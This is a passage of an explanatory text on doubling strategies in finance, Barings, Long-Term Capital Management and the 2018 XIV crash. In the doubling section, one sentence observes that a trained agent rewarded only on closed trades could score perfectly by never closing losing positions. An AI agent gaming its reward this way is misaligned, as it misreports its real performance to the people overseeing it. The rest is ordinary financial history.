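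A trader with a billion-dollar credit line can still double after each loss and will still win nearly every time. But the credit limit means that ruin has a nonzero probability, which it would not have with unlimited credit.

### Doubling without a coin

Averaging down is a common form of doubling after losses, though traders usually don't call it doubling. For example, an investor buys 100 shares at $50, then 200 more when the price drops to $40. Her average cost is now $43.33, so she breaks even if the price recovers to that level rather than to $50. If the price falls to $30, she is down $4,000, twice what she would have lost without the second purchase.

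Another form involves no extra buying. Suppose a gambler with 1,023 to lose bets 1 at a time on a fair coin and stops when she is 1 ahead or has lost everything. Because the coin is fair, her expected gain is zero, so she wins 1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and loses 1,023 with probability 1/1,024. The doubler has the same odds but needs only about two tosses on average, while she needs 1,023. A trader who sells winners quickly and never closes a losing position is playing this slow version. All her closed trades are profitable, so she would get a perfect score on any measure that counts only closed trades, including a trained agent's reward if it is calculated that way.

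In *Double or Nothing*, a working draft about the Australian managers discussed earlier, Brown, Gallagher and colleagues (2004) calculated how doubling affects a fund manager's Sharpe ratio. They put their borrowing trader into a market like the stock market, with 24 trading periods a year. Across all outcomes, his annual Sharpe ratio is 0.05, compared with 0.70 for holding the market. A manager who loses more than twice his initial position would be fired, but the 99.61 per cent of managers who avoid this in any one year have a Sharpe ratio of 1.96.

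Option selling does better than doubling in the same draft. Selling a call and a put while holding the market raises the Sharpe ratio by about 18 per cent, even when every outcome is counted. Doubling raises the ratio only for traders who haven't yet had the large loss, so a manager who understood this would have little reason to choose it before he had a loss to recover. Brown and colleagues therefore look to psychology to explain the choice. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people tended to take sure gains but gamble to avoid losses, and a trader with those preferences sells after a gain and buys more after a loss. Some neural networks have also learned to double, so the behaviour doesn't require a fear of embarrassment.

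Pay can make doubling more tempting. The draft attributes losses of roughly A$360 million at National Australia Bank to doubling by four currency-option traders. They had just received bonuses of around A$200,000 each, and their superior had received A$500,000.

### Nick Leeson at Barings

Leeson's job was supposed to carry almost no risk. Futures on the Nikkei 225, the Japanese stock index, traded both in Osaka and on SIMEX, the Singapore exchange, and he was meant to buy them where they were cheaper and sell them on the other exchange. Barings put him in charge of both the trading and the accounts. The details of what he did instead come from Brown and Steenbeek and the two official inquiries they drew on. Lim and Tan carried out one for Singapore's finance ministry, and the other is the British Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995).

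Leeson's doubling worked for a while. In his memoir, he describes being about £6 million down in 1993 and increasing his position until a rising market in July put him back in profit. "I redoubled my exposure," he writes. He remembers being very happy that night, but by the following Monday he was using the hidden account again.

Then the trades stopped recovering the losses. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that the British inquiry had found losses of over £20 million by the end of 1993 and over £200 million by the end of 1994 (Hansard, 1995). *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’* puts the final figure at £827 million. About three-quarters of the money was therefore lost in the last two months, after two and a half years of trading.

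The losses were uneven even within those two months. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that Leeson had recovered that year's losses in early February 1995, and that most of the net losses came in the last two weeks. With better luck in February, he might have recovered his losses as he had in July 1993.

The margin that SIMEX required on Leeson's futures acted as his credit limit, and much of his fraud consisted of getting around it. He told London that the exchange wanted money in advance, and London sent it. He also had his staff record fictitious trades at the end of the day and reverse them the next morning. In an example from the Singapore inquiry, an account holds 27,000 contracts for Leeson and 30,000 on the other side for a client. A fictitious sale of 26,000 contracts from Leeson to the client appears to leave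 Leeson with 1,000 and the client with 4,000, so the exchange asks for margin on 5,000 contracts instead of 57,000.

Leeson also raised cash by selling straddles, which depended on a calm market, and used the premiums to support a bet that the Nikkei would rise. At the end of December 1994, his option portfolio was worth about $178 million. On 17 January an earthquake hit Kobe and the market dropped. By the end of February the options showed a loss of about $108 million, on top of the losses on the futures. A trader who funds his doubling this way loses part of his funding in the same market drop that requires him to double.

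Brown and Steenbeek first tested whether Leeson really doubled by looking at the total volume of Nikkei futures traded on SIMEX each day. He lost money when Japanese shares fell or government bonds rose, so if he was doubling, volume should have risen after such bad news but not after good news. From July to October 1994 they found no significant relationship. From November until the collapse, each percentage point of bad news was followed by about 4,400 extra contracts the next day, compared with a base of about 26,000, and good news had no significant effect. But this relationship explained only 9 per cent of the variation in volume after bad days, and the figures don't identify who was trading. The same test on government bond futures found no such pattern.

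Their second test used Leeson's own trading account from 26 January 1995 onward. His position grew as his losses grew, and he sold only modestly, when he was ahead. The relationship was significant at the 1 per cent level, but four weeks is a short period, and two quantities that both grow steadily during a falling market will look related whatever the trader intends. The timing of his sales and what he wrote in his memoir are more convincing evidence. He essentially followed the doubling rule, though he probably didn't multiply his position by exactly two each time.

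Leeson defended his buying by arguing that it would push prices up. If it had, doubling would have been less foolish, because he would have been improving his own odds. Brown and Steenbeek found that Nikkei futures became slightly more expensive in Singapore than in Osaka during his last months of trading, by 0.5 to 0.7 points on an index above 15,000. But a gap of about 0.5 points remained months after he left, so it's hard to attribute the difference to his buying.

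Leeson's good record protected him throughout. His group's 1994 profit was five times the planned amount, and the bank's chairman, Peter Baring, had concluded that it was "not actually terribly difficult" to make money in securities. Internal auditors warned that summer about Leeson's control of both dealing and settlement, but the bank left him in place because of his experience and the profits he had generated, according to National Library Board Singapore's *Collapse of Barings*. In the House of Lords debate on the inquiry, recorded in Hansard, Lord Eatwell cited "total management failure" alongside Leeson's concealed trading among the causes. Doubling explains the pattern of the losses, but their size depended on how long other people kept supplying the money. If someone had stopped Leeson at the end of January, the loss would have been about a quarter as large, and Barings could probably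 have absorbed it.

### Doubling compared with a copied put

The trading of Lo's second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, would look a lot like Leeson's to anyone who saw only its trades. The fund starts with 7,057 shares of a stock at $40, and in the third week, as described earlier, it goes from 5,850 shares to 33,013 at $36.50. Its holding grows more than fivefold after a single 9 per cent fall in the price, so over that week it buys faster than someone who doubles after each loss would.

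The put the fund copies has a strike price of $25, runs for two years and covers 10 million shares. To copy an option, a trader holds the number of shares that would gain or lose as much as the option for a small move in the stock price. While the stock is far above $25, the put will probably expire worthless and its value hardly changes when the stock moves, so a few thousand shares are enough. As the stock falls, a payout becomes more likely and the put's value changes more with each move, so the fund must buy more shares.

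The number of shares depends on the stock price and the time left, not on the fund's past losses. In Lo's table of weekly positions, when the price is back at $40 in week 24, the fund holds only 2,445 shares, about a third of what it held at that price at the start, because the stock has less time to fall below the put's strike price. By contrast, a doubler who has recovered her losses goes back to her original stake. An inspector with several months of positions could use this difference to tell the two apart, but would struggle with only one bad week.

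The fund copying the put also has a maximum position of 10 million shares, which it reaches when the stock is so far below $25 that the put is certain to pay out. Each further $1 fall then costs the put's seller $1 for every share covered, and the fund needs 10 million shares to match that loss. The 33,013 shares that looked so aggressive are about 0.33 per cent of the maximum. If the stock became worthless, the put would pay out $250 million. That is an enormous sum for a fund that started with $282,281 of the stock, but anyone who knew about the put could have calculated it on the first day.

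Pure doubling has no such maximum except the bankroll. A trader who started with the same 7,057 shares and doubled after every loss would hold more than 14 million after eleven losses in a row and nearly 29 million after twelve, and she would keep buying until her lenders stopped her.

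## How did Long-Term Capital Management go from steady gains to collapse?

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that began trading in February 1994 and nearly went bankrupt in September 1998. John Meriwether founded it with colleagues from the bond-trading group he had led at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who had helped create the theory of option pricing, were also partners. LTCM spread its money over many countries and kinds of trade, whereas Leeson had mostly made one enormous bet on Japanese markets. LTCM also hedged most of its trades against general rises and falls in the market, but it still lost more than nine-tenths of its capital in under nine months.

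### Four good years

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) earned its investors 19.9 per cent after fees in its first eleven months, 42.8 per cent in 1995 and 40.8 per cent in 1996. These figures come from MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, a chapter of a 2006 book that draws on interviews with the partners and on a Harvard case study by André Perold. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the official US report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, gives a return of slightly less than 20 per cent for 1997. Someone who invested at the start would have nearly tripled their money by the end of that year. Returns were also steadier than LTCM had told investors to expect, with an annual volatility of about 11 per cent rather than 20.

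Most of the price differences that LTCM traded on were tiny. One partner described the method as scooping up loose nickels, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *When Genius Failed*, a review of a book about the fund. LTCM borrowed to turn these small differences into worthwhile profits. Between June 1994 and December 1997, it held between $14 and $31 of assets for each dollar of its own capital.

By 1997 the partners were finding fewer good trades. At the end of the year LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors, which reduced its capital from about $7.5 billion to $4.8 billion, but it apparently kept its positions the same size. With assets of about $125 billion, its leverage therefore rose from roughly 17 to 26. MacKenzie points out that the five biggest US investment banks had average leverage of 27 at the end of 1998, so LTCM's was not unusual for Wall Street. But banks have other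 income to cover trading losses, and LTCM had very little.

### A convergence trade

Traders called LTCM's business arbitrage, but it needed some capital and carried some risk, unlike the sure profits that finance theory calls arbitrage. In *The Sociology of Arbitrage*, a reply to MacKenzie's work, Hardie argues that much of what traders call arbitrage is similar to what most other investors do.

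One of the simplest versions uses two US government bonds. Investors like the newest 30-year bond because it is the easiest to buy and sell, so it costs slightly more than a nearly identical bond issued a few months earlier. Its yield, the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures, is therefore slightly lower. In the 1990s the gap between the two yields was rarely much more than a tenth of a percentage point.

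A convergence trader buys the older bond and sells the newest one short, meaning she borrows it and sells it. Once the government issues another bond, the one she sold is no longer the newest, and its yield should move towards that of the older bond. She then sells the older bond, buys back the one she borrowed and returns it to its owner.

Suppose she has $1 billion of each. At a yield of about 6 per cent, the price of a 30-year bond changes by about 1.4 per cent for each tenth of a percentage point in yield. If a gap of a tenth of a point closes, she makes about $14 million before financing costs. A general rise or fall in interest rates has little effect on her profit, because it affects both bonds about equally.

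She can borrow most of the $1 billion needed to earn the 1.4 per cent gain. Lenders in this market usually advanced about 98 per cent of a bond's price and held the bond as collateral, so she needs about $20 million of her own for the purchase, plus a reserve. MacKenzie gives figures for a related trade that LTCM made, on the gap between government bond yields and the fixed rate on interest-rate swaps (contracts to exchange fixed for floating interest payments). LTCM held a $5 billion position with $100 million to $125 million of capital and made $35 million, a return of 28 to 35 per cent in eight months or less.

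If the gap between the two 30-year bonds widens to two tenths before it closes, the trader is down $14 million and her lenders want more collateral. The gap tends to widen when investors are frightened, because that is when they will pay most for a bond they can sell quickly. Her results therefore resemble a put seller's, although she has sold no option and received no premium. Unlike a put seller, she should recover her loss and still make her profit, unless she has borrowed so much that she can't wait for the gap to close.

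### Selling five-year options

LTCM literally shorted volatility by selling long-dated share-index options. In 1997, banks were selling savings products that rose with the stock market but guaranteed a limit to losses. The banks wanted long-dated options to cover these guarantees, and few people were selling them. Five-year options on the S&P 500 had an implied volatility of 20 per cent or more, although the index had fluctuated by only 10 to 13 per cent a year for several years.

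LTCM sold large quantities of these options and hedged against rises and falls in the index with index futures and sometimes short-dated options. This left it with mostly a bet on volatility. If the index kept fluctuating by 13 per cent a year, the hedging would cost less than the premium and LTCM would keep the difference.

Suppose a trader sells a five-year put on an index at 100, with a strike price of 100. The standard option formula, ignoring interest and dividends, gives a price of 17.7 at an implied volatility of 20 per cent and 11.6 at 13 per cent. If she sells at 17.7 and expects volatility of 13 per cent, she expects to earn the difference of 6.1 over five years. But she and the buyer revalue the option every day, and whoever has lost money posts collateral. By September 1998, the average implied volatility of these S&P 500 options was 30.3 per cent. At that level the put costs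 26.5 even if the index is still at 100, so the seller has an immediate loss of 8.8. She must post that amount, about half the premium she received, years before anyone knows how volatile the index will turn out to be.

LTCM's bond trades, swap trades and bets on company mergers did not involve selling volatility as its options trades did, but they also depended on calm markets. The President's Working Group concluded that LTCM had diversified across markets but not across strategies, because in nearly every market it was betting that the extra return on risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink.

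### The losses of 1998

LTCM's capital fell from $4.8 billion to $4.1 billion in the first seven months of 1998. On 17 August, Russia defaulted on its rouble debt and devalued the currency. LTCM lost only a modest amount in Russia, but investors around the world rushed into safe, easily sold assets, which LTCM had sold short in many of its trades.

On 21 August alone LTCM lost $550 million, as swap spreads (the gaps between swap rates and government bond yields) widened sharply in the US and Britain and a merger it had bet on fell through. In August as a whole it lost $1.8 billion, or 44 per cent of its capital. It still had about $125 billion of assets, so its leverage had risen to about 54 to 1.

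Share-index options and swap spreads caused about two-thirds of LTCM's losses, according to MacKenzie. Algorithmics' *Lessons from Funds* puts the total at $4.4 billion, so these two kinds of trade lost roughly $2.9 billion. The rest came from many smaller positions. One was a bet on the relative share prices of Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that divided the income of a single oil group in a fixed ratio. Royal Dutch had traded about 8 per cent above its fair price relative to Shell in 1997, and LTCM expected the premium to shrink. During the crisis, the premium sometimes rose above 17 per cent.

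The August loss alone did not cause LTCM to collapse. The fund had about $4 billion of working capital, including a credit line, and was using only $2.1 billion of it to finance positions. It had also required investors to leave their money in for at least three years, so they couldn't all withdraw it in a panic.

On 2 September, Meriwether faxed investors the news of the loss and invited them to put in more money. He argued that prices had moved so far that the opportunities were among the best LTCM had ever seen. A gambler who doubles the bet after each loss might say much the same, but Meriwether's argument was better because a bond pair whose gap has doubled offers twice the profit if the gap closes, whereas a run of tails does not make heads more likely.

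The fax was on the internet within minutes, and the banks on the other side of LTCM's trades began to prepare for its failure. Hardly anyone was trading five-year options by then, so a bank could defend a wide range of prices when it revalued its contracts. A bank that expected LTCM to collapse had good reason to choose a high price, because LTCM would then have to post more collateral, which the bank would keep if the fund failed. These valuations cost LTCM about $1 billion in September, roughly half of that month's losses.

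By 20 September, bankruptcy was certain unless someone stepped in. LTCM estimated that a default would cost its 17 largest counterparties (the firms on the other side of its trades) between $3 billion and $5 billion in total. On 23 September, after another group's offer to buy the portfolio had fallen through, fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90 per cent of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks and urged the firms to find the least disruptive solution, but it put in no money. The firms sold the portfolio gradually and finished by December 1999.

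### Jorion's argument about optimisation

LTCM's risk model estimated the fund's annual volatility at 14.5 per cent, or about 4.2 per cent a month. The August loss was more than ten times the monthly figure, so the model was badly wrong.

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, argued that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its risks. He also criticised LTCM for using the same covariance matrix, a table of estimated volatilities and correlations, both to choose its positions and to measure their risk. This was a problem because maximising profit at a given level of measured risk favours trades whose risk the table understates.

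An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. A fund can choose between two unrelated convergence trades, A and B. Each should earn 0.5 per cent a year on the size of the position, and each has a true volatility of 2 per cent. The fund doesn't know this. In its five years of data, A happened to have a volatility of 1 per cent and B a volatility of 3 per cent. The fund wants to earn as much as it can while keeping its overall volatility at 15 per cent of its capital. The standard solution is to make each position proportional to

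expected return / variance

Variance is the square of volatility, so A appears to have a ninth of B's variance and gets nine times as much money.

| | Position in A, as a multiple of capital | Position in B | Expected return | Volatility according to the data | True volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 14.2 | 1.6 | 7.9% | 15% | 28.6% |
| Equal amounts | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7% | 15% | 13.4% |

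The data are right on average, and a fund that divides its money equally ends up slightly safer than it intended, but the optimising fund takes nearly twice the risk it wanted. Its risk report will always show 15 per cent, despite the extra risk, because it uses the same numbers.

Convergence trades are especially sensitive to this kind of error. If two bonds each have a volatility of 5 per cent and a correlation of ρ, the volatility of a position that is long one and short the other is

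5% × √(2(1 − ρ))

The estimated risk is 1 per cent when the correlation between the two bonds is 0.98 and 2 per cent when it is 0.92. Slightly overestimating the correlation can therefore halve the estimated risk, which raises the amount of borrowing the optimiser selects.

The bias also leads towards short volatility, because selling options looks good in data from a calm period. Jorion (1999) wrote in an earlier version of his paper that the method favours positions that look like arbitrage on recent history but are bets on extreme events, "like selling options".

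A uniform safety margin reduces the size of a fund's bets without correcting its choice of bets. LTCM's partners made some allowance for imperfect data. The observed correlations between their trades were 0.1 or less, and they ran their analyses at about 0.3. They also raised the estimated volatility of the US swap spread by a quarter, from 12 to 15 hundredths of a percentage point a year. But in the example, raising both estimates by a quarter still leaves A with nine times as much money as B, and the fund's true volatility falls only to 22.9 per cent, well above its limit.

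The partners also stress-tested for events such as a stock-market crash and a default by Italy. They knew that a rush to safe assets could hurt them, but they expected other traders to step in and buy once prices had moved far enough. That assumption proved more damaging than any single number in the model.

### Did imitators cause the crash?

During the crisis, the correlation between LTCM's trades jumped to about 0.7, but this explains only part of the August loss. LTCM listed thirteen major positions. If they were equal in size, raising their correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 would increase the fund's overall volatility by only about 43 per cent. Even with that increase, a loss of 44 per cent would have been about seven times the expected monthly volatility. The individual prices must also have moved much further than LTCM had allowed for.

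MacKenzie attributes the collapse to crowding. LTCM's success had led other hedge funds and banks to look for the same trades, and by 1998 many held overlapping parts of what he calls a "superportfolio". When some sold, prices moved against the rest, who then had to sell as well. Economically unrelated trades could fall together because the same investors held them.

The selling began before Russia's default. On 7 July, Salomon announced that it was closing its US arbitrage desk, which had been losing money. It had another desk sell the portfolio, and because that desk was not accountable for the resulting losses, it had little reason to sell slowly. Later in the summer, a large British bank abandoned its bet on UK swap spreads because its managers disliked the daily swings. Some banks also had rules that forced traders to cut their positions when measured risk reached a limit, which meant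 selling when prices were falling.

MacKenzie tested this explanation against the simpler one, that frightened investors wanted safe assets. A general rush to safety should have widened swap spreads everywhere. If crowded trades were unravelling, spreads should have widened most where LTCM and its imitators had bet on narrowing. The averages, in hundredths of a percentage point, were:

| Swap spread | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Rise | LTCM's bet |
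|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 41 | 64 | 23 | Narrowing |
| UK | 52 | 92 | 40 | Narrowing |
| France | 17 | 23 | 6 | Widening |
| Japan | 34 | 41 | 7 | Neutral |

Options showed a similar pattern. The implied volatility of five-year options rose by 7.1 to 9.5 percentage points on the five American and European indices where LTCM had sold them, but by only 4.7 points on the Nikkei, where it hadn't. MacKenzie had price data for nine of the thirteen major positions, and all nine fitted the crowding explanation. Five were inconsistent with a pure rush to safety, and the other four may have been too.

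This evidence is good, though not quite as strong as it looks. The French spread started low, and its rise of 6 was an increase of about a third, compared with a little over half in the US. The price data came from JWM Partners, Meriwether's next fund, and much of the rest came from interviews with people who might prefer to blame imitators. MacKenzie also accepts that his tests can't separate selling by imitators from the run on LTCM, since both would have moved the same prices.

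The run showed more clearly in the small market for hurricane bonds, which pay investors for taking on part of the risk of storm damage. LTCM owned some of these bonds. On 2 September, the day of Meriwether's fax, their price fell by 20 per cent, although the risk of hurricanes had not increased.

Crowding fits well with Jorion's argument. While imitators were building up their positions, their buying probably helped prices converge, which made LTCM's trades more profitable and may also have made them look safer in the data. If so, LTCM was measuring its risk while imitators were pushing prices in its favour, and even the most careful statistical analysis would not have shown what would happen when they tried to exit their positions.

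### Would the trades have recovered?

Some of LTCM's trades were right in the end. The premium on Royal Dutch shares, for example, had vanished by the spring of 2001. People who see LTCM mainly as the victim of a run take this as evidence that its judgement of prices was sound and that it failed because it had to sell at the worst moment.

That is probably true of at least some positions, but it is a weak defence of the strategy as a whole. A fund that borrows this much is betting on when prices will converge as well as whether they will, and the prices in the Royal Dutch trade took more than two years after the rescue to converge. Returning $2.7 billion to investors made waiting much harder. If LTCM had kept the money and lost the same $4.4 billion, it would have had about $3.1 billion left instead of $0.4 billion. It might then have avoided the run and much of the September loss.

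Luck also contributed to the collapse. Jorion (2009) accepts in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* that even flawless risk management can't rule out large losses. But a fund that can survive only if other traders stay calm depends a good deal on luck.

### The partners' own money

LTCM told its investors and lenders very little about its positions, and avoided placing both halves of a trade with the same bank. The President's Working Group found that these firms almost certainly did not understand the risks. They accepted the lack of information because of the partners' reputations and record, and because LTCM was a profitable customer.

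The secrecy was meant to stop competitors from copying the trades, though it looks like concealment. The partners also had much of their own wealth in the fund. *Long-Term Capital Management (A), Rise and Fall* (Hoyt and Neale, 2001) reports that they lost their entire investments and that some went into personal debt. In MacKenzie's slightly milder account, the partners and outside investors together kept $400 million, about a tenth of what their holdings had recently been worth. If the partners had known that a crash would ruin the fund, they would hardly have left their savings in it or returned $2.7 billion to investors months earlier, when that money could have absorbed part of the loss.

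The partners' own investment in the fund is much weaker evidence that the risks were reasonable. They earned fees on the fund's profits, and borrowing more raised the profit on each dollar of capital as long as nothing went wrong. MacKenzie could find hardly anyone, inside or outside LTCM, who had demonstrably called the fund reckless before the crisis. Like everyone else, the partners had four years of excellent results to reassure them, and they relied on those results when investing their own money.

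## What destroyed the short-volatility products in February 2018?

On 5 February 2018, two popular products that bet on calm markets lost about 96 per cent of their value, mostly in under an hour. Their own trading probably caused a large part of the loss. The better known was XIV, an exchange-traded note issued by Credit Suisse. An exchange-traded note is a debt that investors can trade like a share, and the issuer repays it according to a published formula. The other was SVXY, a ProShares fund with nearly the same design.

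### How XIV made money

Nobody can buy or sell the VIX itself, so traders use VIX futures, which gain or lose $1,000 for each point the price moves. XIV gave its holders the opposite of the daily return on a mix of the two nearest futures, with an average of one month left to run. If r is the day's return on the mix, the formula that Credit Suisse (2014) set out in the prospectus was essentially

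value at today's close = value at yesterday's close × (1 − r)

plus a little interest, minus a fee of 1.35 per cent a year.

In calm markets VIX futures usually cost more than the VIX, because buyers will pay extra for protection. A future's price must match the VIX at expiry, so it tends to drift down. Suppose the VIX is at 11 and a future with a month left costs 12.5. If the VIX is still at 11 a month later, the future will have dropped to 11 and a short seller will have gained 12 per cent. The futures index that XIV tracked started at 100,000 in December 2005 and stood at about 1,085 in March 2014, a fall of almost 99 per cent.

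Betting against that index had been very profitable. Maizels, a Bank of England economist, calculates in *Is the tail wagging the dog?* that holders of products like XIV multiplied their money by about eight between 2013 and 2017. Roy (2018) reports in *Historic Vol Spike Rattles 2 Inverse VIX ETPs* that XIV and SVXY each gained more than 181 per cent in 2017 alone. Harvard's endowment bought a small position in SVXY late that year. Adjusted for a later split, XIV rose from $10 at its launch in November 2010 to $108.37 on Friday 2 February 2018.

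Credit Suisse had warned in the 2014 prospectus that the notes' value was "likely to be close to zero after 20 years", and that it didn't expect anyone to hold them to maturity. The warning covered six notes, including some that bet on rising volatility, so it wasn't a specific forecast for XIV. But there was good reason for it, because large swings in futures prices reduce XIV's value even if futures end up where they began. If futures rise by 10 per cent and then return to their starting price, XIV loses 10 per cent and then gains 9.1 per cent of what is left, which leaves it down 1.8 per cent. If futures doubled in a single day, XIV would lose all its value.

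XIV was worth about $29 when Credit Suisse issued that edition, and investors who held it despite the warning nearly quadrupled their money over the next four years. By the evening of Monday 5 February, it was worth $4.22. Anyone who had held it since launch had lost 58 per cent of their investment, after being up more than 900 per cent on the Friday before.

### The trade at the end of the day

To deliver the opposite of the futures' daily return, XIV's issuer had to start every day with a short position equal to the note's current value. If a fund has $100 of assets and is short $100 of futures, a 10 per cent rise in futures leaves it with $90 of assets and a $110 short position. It must then buy $20 of futures to reduce the short position to $90.

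A fund that targets twice the daily return has to buy as well. It starts with $100 of assets and $200 of futures. After the same rise, it has $120 of assets and $220 of futures, but it needs $240 of futures, so it buys $20 more.

In general, a fund with assets A and multiple L holds futures worth L × A. After a return of r, its assets are A(1 + Lr) and its futures are worth LA(1 + r). It needs futures worth LA(1 + Lr), so it must trade the difference:

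LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = L(L − 1) × r × A

L(L − 1) equals 2 for a multiple of either −1 or +2. It equals 0 for a multiple of 1, so an ordinary fund doesn't need to trade. When futures fall, r is negative and the −1 and +2 funds both sell, and when futures rise they both buy, so their trades always push the market in the direction it has already moved.

These trades were large even on the Friday before the crash. News that US wages had grown at their fastest rate since 2009 made investors fear higher interest rates, and the nearest VIX future rose by 13 per cent. Le Moign and Raillon (2018), in *Heightened Volatility in Early February 2018*, a study for the French markets regulator, calculated that Credit Suisse would have needed to be short about 138,000 futures on Thursday to match XIV, which had $1.9 billion of assets. After Friday's rise it needed only about 106,000, so it had to buy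 about 32,000. The formula gives nearly the same answer, since 2 × 0.13 × $1.9 billion is $494 million, or about 31,700 contracts at the new price.

By that evening, XIV and SVXY had about $3.07 billion of assets between them, and the two main funds with a multiple of +2 had about $0.78 billion. Together they would need to buy $7.7 billion × r of futures after the next rise. With the nearest future at 15.6 points, that comes to:

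| Rise in futures | Futures to buy | Contracts at the new price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.8 billion | 45,000 |
| 50% | $3.9 billion | 165,000 |
| 96% | $7.4 billion | 242,000 |

These figures assume that all the futures had the same price and that the issuers hedged only with futures. They agree fairly well with estimates from the Bank of England's market contacts that issuers needed to buy between 120,000 and 250,000 contracts on 5 February. According to Maizels, this was 55 to 110 per cent of a normal day's trading in the two nearest futures, and the issuers needed to do most of the buying shortly before the VIX futures market settled at 4:15 pm.

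### Monday afternoon

Other traders could do the same arithmetic. In the BIS account, they knew that both kinds of fund would be buying at the end of the day, and some began bidding up VIX futures at around 3:30 pm. Roy's prices for the March future show how fast the market moved after that:

| New York time | March future, rise since Friday | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 3:30 pm | 11% | Traders start buying ahead of the funds |
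| 4:00 pm | 48% | Stock market closes, with XIV trading at $99 |
| 4:08 pm | – | 115,862 VIX futures change hands in one minute |
| 4:10 pm | 95% | |
| 4:15 pm | 87% | Futures settle, which fixes the value of XIV |

Over the whole day, the S&P 500 fell about 4 per cent and the VIX rose 20 points to more than double its Friday level. This was the VIX's biggest one-day rise since the crash of 1987.

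The BIS gives the figure of 115,862 contracts, roughly a quarter of the whole market. Le Moign and Raillon found much lower volumes. In their data for the two nearest futures, the busiest minute was the last one before 4:15 pm, with 16,745 contracts. The two counts probably include different kinds of trade, but the gap is large enough that the higher figure is weak evidence on its own. The price data are more consistent. In the French data, the nearest future rose 17.6 points, about 10 of them after the stock market had closed.

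An issuer could profit from the rush to buy futures. XIV investors' payout was based on the 4:15 pm settlement price, even if Credit Suisse had bought its futures for less earlier. Le Moign and Raillon calculate that a single firm making all the purchases in the last three minutes could have earned about $48 million this way. Their calculation shows the incentive but doesn't establish that anyone acted on it.

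### Was the loss 96 per cent or 84?

Going into Monday, XIV was based 36 per cent on the February future and 64 per cent on the March one. The February future rose by 112.6 per cent and the March future by 86.8 per cent, so XIV's loss was

0.36 × 112.6% + 0.64 × 86.8% = 96.1%

Reports of XIV's value on Friday differ. *Inverse VIX ETN Shuts Down* (2018) calculates a loss of 96.3 per cent, from $115.55 on Friday to a value of $4.22 on Monday. But $115.55 was XIV's trading price on Friday. Figures in Schaeffer's Investment Research's *Credit Suisse Sets XIV Redemption Date After VIX Spike* (2018) confirm this, since a 14.3 per cent drop from that price gives the $99 at which XIV traded at Monday's close. The official value on Friday, calculated from the futures, was $108.37, according to Credit Suisse (2018). A fall from $108.37 to $4.22 is a loss of 96.1 per cent.

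The BIS puts the fall at 84 per cent, most likely because it also used market prices. *XIV hedging rule helped protect Credit Suisse* reports that XIV fell 85 per cent, from $99 at the stock market's close to $15 in after-hours trading.

XIV's market price had stopped tracking the futures well before that. If both futures were up by about 48 per cent at 4:00 pm, as the March one was, XIV was worth about $56 while people were paying $99 for it. In *Material Misrepresentations in XIV’s Prospectus Led to $700 Million in Losses*, McCann, Meng and colleagues blame losses of that size on what Credit Suisse had told investors. The paper comes from SLCG, a consultancy that works on investors' lawsuits, so its view of who was to blame should be treated with some caution.

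Credit Suisse had the right to end the note if its value fell to 20 per cent or less of the previous day's close. The clause protected the bank, which would have to cover any loss on the short position beyond what investors had put in. Credit Suisse announced the next morning that it would use this right, and paid investors the note's value on 15 February. The bank said it had made no trading loss. Since mid-2016 it had required firms that wanted new XIV units to supply the hedges for them.

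SLCG quotes the January 2018 prospectus, in which Credit Suisse warned that a one-day rise of more than 80 per cent in futures would very probably trigger the clause. SVXY lost just as much as XIV, but it had no such clause and stayed open. Three days after Credit Suisse announced the end of XIV, investors put $300 million into SVXY in one day.

### How much of the rise did the funds cause?

Patrick Augustin, Ing-Haw Cheng and Ludovic Van den Bergen blame a feedback loop in a concentrated market, according to CFA Institute's *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products*, a summary of their 2021 paper. The funds' purchases raised VIX futures prices, which reduced the inverse funds' assets and forced them to buy more. Because these products held a large share of the market, there weren't enough other traders to absorb the orders.

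A simple model shows how quickly this can get out of hand. Let s be the rise in futures that would have happened without the funds, and suppose that each $1 billion of purchases raises futures by a further fraction k. The funds buy $7.7 billion × r, so

r = s + 7.7 × k × r

which gives

r = s / (1 − 7.7k)

Suppose s is 20 per cent. If $1 billion of purchases raises prices by 5 per cent, the total rise is 33 per cent. If it raises them by 10 per cent, the total is 87 per cent. If k is above 13 per cent, the equation has no sensible solution, because each round of purchases forces a larger one. Prices then keep rising until the inverse funds have closed their positions or other sellers step in. These values of k are invented, and k would not be constant in a real market. But the market was thinnest after the stock market closed, just when the funds had to buy.

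Several pieces of evidence suggest that the loop was real. More than half of the rise in the nearest VIX future came in the fifteen minutes after the stock market closed. Over the five years to March 2018, that future typically rose by about 5 per cent when S&P 500 futures fell by 1 per cent, so a 4.2 per cent fall would imply a rise of about 21 per cent, but the actual rise was 112.6 per cent. The next day, the future lost 9.3 of the 17.6 points it had gained, as one would expect if forced buyers had briefly pushed the price too high. The BIS estimated that expectations of future volatility had risen far less than the VIX had.

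The comparison with S&P 500 futures is the weakest of these. The five-year relationship explains only a little over half of the variation, and volatility may well rise more than proportionally in a large fall. VIX futures were also unusually cheap before the crash, which made any rise larger in percentage terms. From a starting price of 30, a 17.6-point jump would have been a 59 per cent rise, and XIV would have survived it. Other traders had also been buying ahead of the funds. Still, it's hard to see what other than the funds' buying would have made VIX futures rise so fast after 4:00 pm.

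There is much less evidence that the funds pushed down the stock market. The BIS points out that VIX futures moved before S&P 500 futures that day, and that dealers who sold VIX futures to the funds hedged by selling S&P 500 futures. But Le Moign and Raillon find a noticeable effect only in the last three minutes, after most of the day's fall, and the Bank of England's contacts doubted that such products usually affect share prices at all.

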